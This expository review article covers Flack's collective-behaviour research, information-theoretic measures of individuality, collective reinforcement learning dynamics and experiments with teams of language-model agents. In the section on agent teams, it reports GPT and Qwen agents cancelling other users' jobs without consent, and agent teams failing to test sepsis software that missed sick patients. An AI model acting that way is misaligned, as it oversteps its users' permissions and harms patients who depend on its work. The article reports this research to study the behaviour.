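*An Investigation into the Causal Mechanism of Political Opinion Dynamics* (Widler, Kamińska and colleagues, 2025) applies Flack's criteria to a simulated society of 2,500 agents. Each agent keeps a running score for every choice on an issue and tells others only its highest-scoring choice. At every step, each agent hears from one randomly selected agent and raises its own score for that agent's choice. Each agent also has a community label. In the main results, a message from the same community adds 20 points. A message from another community adds one point or nothing, depending on the settings. Agents occasionally switch labels, which carries opinions between communities.

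The result depended mainly on how often agents dropped their labels.

| Chance of dropping a label at each step | Typical result |
|---|---|
| 0, with agents ignoring other communities | Each community agrees internally within about 500 steps, but the communities stay divided |
| 0.001 | Communities agree internally, become mixed again as members move, and reach a general consensus after about 10,000 steps |
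| 0.01 | Communities come to favour the same choice by about step 500, and nearly everyone agrees by step 1,000 to 2,000 |

Even very rare movement was enough for everyone to agree eventually. In one run with a probability of 0.0001, about one agent dropped its label every four steps. Nearly all the communities had settled on their own choices by step 200, and everyone agreed by about step 55,000.

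Widler and colleagues attribute the consensus to downward causation. Agents never forget, so their scores keep growing and each new message matters less. Opinions in a community therefore change more and more slowly, and the majority choice becomes a good predictor of what members will later prefer. The researchers suggest that polarisation might occur when communities receive conflicting pictures of what the wider society thinks.

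The model shows that simple exchanges can produce the pattern Flack describes, but it doesn't overcome the redundancy objection. Each agent hears individual messages and never observes the majority, and the rule for adding up scores accounts for everything that follows. The researchers also say that mutual information between levels increases, but the paper reports measures of agreement, not values for mutual information. Within a single run, mutual information would fall to zero once everyone agreed, because there would be no uncertainty left to reduce. Testing this criterion would require comparing many runs that ended in different choices.

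Widler and colleagues suggest that the slow route to consensus is better informed because diverse opinions survive longer. This can't be checked in the model, because no choice in it is right or wrong. They acknowledge that the model still needs empirical validation and that real people have several identities and follow outside media.

### Measuring individuality

Both the theory and the simulation start from components with given boundaries, but in biology those boundaries are often unclear. A human body contains roughly as many microbes as human cells, and in many ant species most workers never reproduce, although the colony persists and adapts. Krakauer told Quanta Magazine that if Darwin had been a microbiologist, the theory of evolution would not have started with the fittest organism.

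*The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020), which Flack co-authored, proposes that an individual is an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. Under this definition, an individual doesn't need a membrane or the ability to reproduce. It can contain other individuals, and individuality is a matter of degree.

Their measures start with entropy, the uncertainty about a variable *X*:

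$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is then the difference between two entropies:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

*H*(*X* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains once we know *Y*. The mutual information is 1 bit if *Y* is an exact copy of a fair coin toss *X*, and 0 if the two are separate tosses. We can also calculate mutual information when we already know a third variable, which we write after a vertical bar.

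Now let *S* be the present state of a candidate individual, *E* the state of its environment and *S*′ the candidate's next state. There are two ways to divide up what *S* and *E* jointly tell us about *S*′:

$$I(S,E;S') = \underbrace{I(S;S')}_{\text{organismal}} + \underbrace{I(E;S'\mid S)}_{\text{environmental}}$$

$$I(S,E;S') = I(E;S') + \underbrace{I(S;S'\mid E)}_{\text{colonial}}$$

In the top line, the candidate's share is everything its own past predicts, and the environment's share is only the remainder. The bottom line counts the environment's share first. Krakauer and colleagues associate a high organismal value with well-adapted organisms, and a high colonial value with microbes and other aggregates that depend on constant interaction with their surroundings. The environmental term identifies structures that the surroundings impose, such as vortices that temperature gradients produce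 in a fluid.

Three simple cases show how the measures differ. In each, *S* and *E* are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. XOR means that *S*′ is 1 if *S* and *E* differ and 0 if they match.

| Rule | *I*(*S*;*S*′), organismal | *I*(*E*;*S*′ given *S*), environmental | *I*(*E*;*S*′) | *I*(*S*;*S*′ given *E*), colonial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S*′ = *S* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *S*′ = *E* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
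| *S*′ = *S* XOR *E* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A candidate that keeps its state scores 1 bit as both an organism and a colony, while one that copies its environment scores 0 on both. A microbe follows the XOR rule if it keeps its state when a chemical is absent and switches when the chemical is present. Neither the microbe's current state nor the presence of the chemical alone helps us predict its next state, but together they determine it exactly. The microbe therefore scores 1 bit as a colony and 0 as an organism.

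The pattern reverses when *S* and *E* always match. Suppose an animal's coat is white exactly when there is snow, and both stay as they are until the next observation. Its present coat then predicts its next coat perfectly, so the organismal value is 1 bit. But the snow predicts the next coat equally well, so the colonial value is 0. Subtracting the colonial value from the organismal value gives +1 for this animal and −1 for the XOR microbe. Krakauer and colleagues interpret this difference as a rough balance of nature against nurture. They acknowledge that researchers still dispute how to separate shared information, as in the coat example, from interactive information, as in XOR.

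In the coat example, the organismal value would be the same whether the animal maintained its own coat or the snow whitened it each time. Bourrat (2024), in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, objects that the measures detect association, not causation, and that a passively rebuilt object isn't an individual. He also denies that the environmental term measures a kind of individuality, because it describes what the surroundings contribute.

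Bourrat proposes instead to set the candidate's state by intervention and measure how much information this gives about its next state. He argues that this is equivalent to the colonial measure in the simple 2020 model. That is true when *S*′ = *S*, but the XOR case is a counterexample if we apply his definition literally. If we set the microbe's state and leave the chemical random, the microbe's next state is still 50–50. The intervention measure is therefore 0, while the colonial measure is 1 bit, and the two agree only if we also keep track of the chemical.

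### Too many individuals

The measures can score any division of the world into a system and its environment. As Bourrat notes, *n* variables allow 2ⁿ − 2 such divisions, so ten variables allow 1,022. Krakauer and colleagues mostly accept having so many candidates. They want a method that could find overlapping individuals and unfamiliar ones, including societies, and they expect it to also recover many of the usual ones.

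But they also show that neither the organismal nor the colonial value ever falls when the system grows. For example, a microbe that stores one bit and a nearby pebble that keeps its colour, which could equally have been black or white, each carry 1 bit into the future. Treated as one system, they carry 2 bits, so the pair scores higher than the microbe alone even though the pebble has nothing to do with the microbe.

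Krakauer and colleagues respond that finding precise boundaries would require a penalty for making the system larger. They don't specify one and leave an algorithm for finding individuals to future work. A fixed penalty per variable wouldn't solve the pebble problem, because below 1 bit it would still favour the pair, and above 1 bit it would exclude the microbe too. They also expect a living individual to have some way of correcting errors and keeping its internal state stable. This suggestion is more promising here because the pebble has no such mechanism, but the three measures don't test for one.

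Bourrat concedes that his causal version can't rule out a tissue or half an organism either. He tentatively suggests choosing the coarsest description at which the measure reaches its maximum. When comparing levels, he also divides the measure by the system's entropy, so that larger systems don't score higher just because they have more possible states. The microbe then scores 1 out of 1, and the microbe and pebble together score 2 out of 2. These scores are tied, so choosing the coarsest description would select the pair.

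## Human societies and AI systems as cooperating collectives

Unlike macaques, which can't redesign their hierarchy, people can rewrite the rules of a market or a health system. Flack and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2020) considered how to do this in "Uncertain times", an essay about the COVID-19 pandemic that the online magazine Aeon published that August. American Scientist published an adapted version, *Uncertain Times* (2020).

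### Designing for an uncertain future

Flack and Mitchell describe human societies as collective, because society-wide effects come from everyone's combined behaviour, and coupled, because people react to each other. For example, a shopper who notices that toilet paper is running out buys extra, which makes the shortage worse. Where behaviour spreads like this, extreme events happen more often than a bell curve would predict. One extreme event also makes others more likely, as when an earthquake triggers aftershocks. Because people adapt, the rules a forecaster uses may stop working.

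They go too far when they write that the last event in a complex system is "almost never informative" about the next. Aftershocks are a counterexample, as is Flack's own finding that knowing which monkeys were in one fight helps predict which will be in the next.

Flack and Mitchell recommend "emergent engineering", which means designing systems that can cope with many possible futures instead of forecasting the most likely one and trying to control it. This includes backup capacity, such as the ability to build and dismantle temporary treatment facilities quickly. It also involves timescales. For example, stock exchanges already halt trading when a crash seems likely. Flack and Mitchell suggest that exchanges could instead limit the size or frequency of trades in dangerous periods and lift the limits when conditions calm, so that a few hours of panic would have less effect on the whole market.

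They also want institutions to be able to adjust how close a system is to a tipping point. Their model is a macaque group in which a small rise in agitation could set off fighting among everyone. The males that policed fights may have controlled how far aggression spread by changing how often they intervened. In human societies, the most radical version of the proposal would guarantee people a high minimum quality of life but no particular set of institutions.

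Flack and Mitchell concede that building in robustness still requires predicting what kind of rare disturbance might do damage. A hospital with spare ventilators is ready for a respiratory virus but not for a cyberattack, and an exchange can only slow trading in dangerous periods if it recognises them in time. Backup genes evolved without any forecasting, but this took many generations in which badly protected organisms died. A government can't try hundreds of pandemic policies and keep the ones that worked. Emergent engineering therefore replaces forecasts of particular events with forecasts of kinds of events, which are easier to make but can still be wrong.

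### Why join complex systems science to machine learning?

Flack returned to the problem of cooperation with a much larger group of collaborators in *Collective cooperative intelligence* (2025). The paper is about social dilemmas such as overfishing, in which each actor gains by acting selfishly but all would be better off if all cooperated. Its fourteen authors include Lewis Hammond of the University of Oxford and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind. Wolfram Barfuss of the University of Bonn designed and ran the research and analysed the data, and all fourteen wrote the paper. Flack therefore shares responsibility for the argument, but the model is Barfuss's work. PNAS accepted the paper in May 2024 and published it in June 2025.

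The authors define collective cooperative intelligence as the ability of a group of intelligent individuals to act together to improve their common welfare by solving or identifying problems the environment poses. They reserve "collective intelligence" for groups of mostly simple individuals and cite Flack, Ipeirotis and colleagues' *Editorial to the Inaugural Issue of Collective Intelligence* (2022). But that editorial roughly defines collective intelligence as groups producing "adaptive, wise, or clever structures and behaviors", which doesn't require the members to be simple.

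Complex systems science often studies cooperation with models simple enough to solve mathematically. In these models, an agent usually cooperates by choosing an action labelled "cooperate", and successful strategies spread because others copy them. This simplicity makes it easier to see why cooperation emerges but leaves out much of what people do, such as planning ahead and working out what others are thinking. The authors cite Flack's "Life's Information Hierarchy" for the point that simple representations may describe real individuals badly.

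In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several AI agents learn by trial and reward in a shared environment. The agents often have to discover for themselves what cooperation consists of. In a simulated fishery, for example, they might have to learn when to fish, where and how much. The simulations take a lot of computation and are highly random, and they have so many adjustable settings that researchers struggle to explain the results.

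Barfuss and colleagues want to combine the learning agents of one field with the mathematics of the other, so they replace the random learning process with equations for its average course. They call this approach collective reinforcement learning dynamics.

### How the agents learn

Each agent has a probability of choosing each action in each state of the environment. After every step, it updates them by this rule:

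$$X_{t+1}(s,a) = \frac{X_t(s,a)\,e^{\alpha\,\delta_t(s,a)}}{Z}$$

*X*ₜ(*s*, *a*) is the probability of choosing action *a* in state *s* at time *t*, and α is the learning rate. The prediction error δ measures how much better or worse the action is than the agent expected, counting both immediate and later rewards. *Z* rescales the results so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.5 and has a learning rate of 1. If the prediction error is 0.2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, the new probability of cooperating is

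$$\frac{0.5\,e^{0.2}}{0.5\,e^{0.2}+0.5\,e^{0}} \approx 0.55$$

With the same errors, another step would raise the probability of cooperating to 0.60, and ten steps in total would raise it to 0.88. An agent that already cooperated 90% of the time would move only to about 92% in one step. In practice the errors change at every step, because the other agent is learning too and the value of cooperating depends on what that agent does.

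The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much weight an agent gives to later rewards. A reward ten steps away gets about 3% of the weight of an immediate one when the discount factor is 0.7, and about 20% when it is 0.85.

### Two agents and a fragile environment

Barfuss and colleagues apply the rule to two agents in a public goods game. Both do better if both cooperate, but each gains immediately by defecting. The environment starts prosperous and can collapse into a degraded state. Each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance of collapse at each step, so the chance is 20% if both defect and zero if both cooperate. After a collapse, each agent receives −5 at every step until the environment recovers. The chance of recovery is 1% per step, so recovery takes 100 steps on average.

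Patience matters because a more patient agent loses more if its defection leads to collapse. By a rough calculation, the expected series of −5 payoffs, discounted back to the moment of collapse, amounts to a loss of about 16 points at a discount factor of 0.7 and about 32 at 0.85. The immediate gain from defecting is the same in both cases.

The researchers ran the model from 250 random pairs of starting strategies for each discount factor. They then ran it again, slowly changing the discount factor as the agents learned.

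| Discount factor | From random starting strategies | Under slow change |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | Both agents end up defecting | Both defect |
| 0.7 to about 0.83 | Both cooperate or both defect, depending on where they start | They continue what they were doing before |
| Above 0.85 | Both end up cooperating | Both cooperate |

In the middle range, average cooperation rises smoothly with the discount factor, although each run ends in either full cooperation or full defection. The average rises because greater patience increases the share of starting points that lead to cooperation. Barfuss and colleagues suggest using this share as a measure of collective cooperative intelligence.

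Near the boundary between the two groups of starting points, tiny differences can decide the outcome. Two runs that began almost identically seemed to settle after about 180 steps and stayed there for over 200 more. Then one pair of agents moved to cooperation and the other to defection. Anyone who had stopped the simulation at step 300 would have concluded that learning was over. Learning also slows down in this range, taking roughly twice as long at a discount factor of about 0.75 as at low values and ten times as long as at high ones.

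The experiment with slow change shows hysteresis, meaning the system's behaviour depends on its history as well as its present conditions. Agents that start out defecting switch to cooperation when the discount factor rises to about 0.83, but cooperating agents don't switch back until it falls to 0.7. At 0.8, a pair could be cooperating or defecting, depending on its history. A small improvement in conditions might therefore not restore cooperation in a group that has stopped, even if the same conditions would have kept the group cooperating. The small difference between the upper thresholds, 0.83 and 0.85, is probably due to rounding, since slow change would normally delay a switch rather than bring it forward.

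Barfuss and colleagues call this dependence on history a form of collective memory. It resembles the slow variables in Flack's earlier work, because the pair's behaviour can outlast the conditions that produced it. But the model's agents don't summarise many events into a signal or estimate any property of the group, so the model doesn't test Flack's account of coarse-graining. Conflicting interests are also only an obstacle in this model, whereas in the macaque model they could improve a group's information.

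Neither agent rewards the other for cooperating or punishes it for defecting. They cooperate because defecting in this environment leaves the defector worse off. The model is therefore more relevant to shared resources that can collapse than to disputes in which one side can take from the other without damaging anything they both need.

### What two idealised learners leave out

The model has two agents, two states and two actions, and the researchers built in cooperation as one of those actions. Two agents can combine the actions in four ways, while twenty agents could combine them in more than a million. Barfuss and colleagues consider it "highly likely" that tipping points and hysteresis also occur in larger learning systems, but they list the conditions as an open question. They also have no general theory of how cooperation emerges among many agents that differ from one another.

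The equations also leave out chance, because they describe agents that learn as if they had unlimited memory of their experience or a perfect model of the current environment. Real learning algorithms work from limited samples, and earlier research by Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn found that the resulting randomness greatly helps agents learn to cooperate. The thresholds could therefore differ from 0.7 and 0.85 even for two ordinary learning agents playing the same game.

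The numbers would be even harder to apply to systems built from large language models, whose agents negotiate in words, follow instructions and may serve different people. Nobody knows what discount factor, if any, would describe how such an agent treats a shared budget. The paper mentions language models only briefly, as a new way to study groups that include both people and machines.

### Teams of AI agents

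Experiments with language-model agents test cooperation in more realistic settings. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each agent served one user with a single coordinator that served everyone. Their 77 scenarios covered a shared computing budget, a queue for adding code to a shared project, a fully booked clinic, and group orders and travel bookings. These are the results for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 when team members could communicate:

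| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Code queue | Value of code added, compared with the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In group orders and bookings, coordinators honoured one user's explicit request about twice as often as teams did.

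The coordinator reads every user's request, while each team member initially receives only its own user's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conflicting interests. Much of the evidence points to poor communication. In the orders and bookings, the agent that completed the transaction had almost always been sent the request, but it had the message in view only 47–67% of the time. The researchers reran failed episodes with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. Claude Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the block.

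In the computing task, many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, although the larger teams also had different scenarios. Adding a team leader improved the Claude teams' results at every size.

Some agents also improved the group's score in ways that few people would call cooperative. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, according to a Claude model that judged consent. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario. Under Barfuss and colleagues' definition, cooperation is voluntary, so a high total score doesn't by itself show that the agents cooperated.

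Agents with the same goal can do worse as a team than one agent working alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, while 28 had sepsis.

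With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's software caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap of the five tested, at 3 points. How safely a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the complete system, notice that it would miss sick patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents outperformed teams by 24 points, but by only 4 once the analysis accounted for these behaviours. The Claude model that identified the behaviours from transcripts had to quote evidence, but it had already been given each run's outcome, which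 could have biased its judgements. Diffusion of responsibility worked less well as an explanation for the news task.

Group chat and mutual review didn't reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and authorized to change anyone's code.

Agents can also fail because they are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete eight jobs if at least six chose option A and at least two chose B. When the researchers showed every agent in a group the same number, 17 of 24 groups sent all nine requests to A and completed only six jobs. When each agent saw a different number, nine groups completed all eight jobs. The overall share of requests to A barely changed, but the choices within each group varied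 more.

Unlike a defector in the public goods game, an agent that overlooks a message or skips a test gains nothing at the others' expense, so making it give more weight to future rewards might not help. Clear roles and better procedures did help, at least in some settings. But both *Worse Together* and *Aligning AI Teams* use repeated separate runs and don't follow one group as it learns over a long period, so they can't show whether teams of language models have the tipping points or the hysteresis that Barfuss and colleagues found.

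### What Flack has said about AI

AI can be a collective in at least three senses. An artificial neural network consists of many simple connected units, a language model is a product of many people's writing, and AI agents can form a population with one another and with humans.

Flack's own words clearly support only the idea of a population. In the Santa Fe Institute's announcement of the journal *Collective Intelligence*, which launched in 2022 with Flack as one of four editors-in-chief, Flack listed "hybrid human-AI systems" among its subjects, alongside neural systems, sports teams and economies. Flack and four co-authors wrote in the journal's editorial that the field had recently begun to consider practical ways of combining artificial and collective intelligence. They asked which mixtures of hierarchy and self-organisation can align the goals of a system's members, and when noise that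 harms an individual might benefit the group. They asked this about collectives in general, but the experiments with team leaders and Barfuss's work on randomness address versions of these questions.

Flack's group lists artificial intelligence among the systems in which it has explored or is exploring its ideas. It is unclear from the list whether this means the units inside a neural network or a population of agents, so the list isn't enough evidence to attribute the neural-network view to Flack.

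The idea that a language model is a product of many people's writing comes from researchers other than Flack. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to markets and bureaucracies, which also compress what many people know into a simplified but usable form. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. The comparison resembles Flack's account of coarse-graining, particularly because prices and official categories influence the people they summarise. But Farrell and colleagues argue that large models should not be viewed primarily as intelligent agents. This fits a chatbot that drafts a letter better than the teams in the 2026 experiments, whose members divided up work, used tools and sometimes cancelled one another's jobs.

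Flack does not appear to have stated a position on AI risk or regulation.
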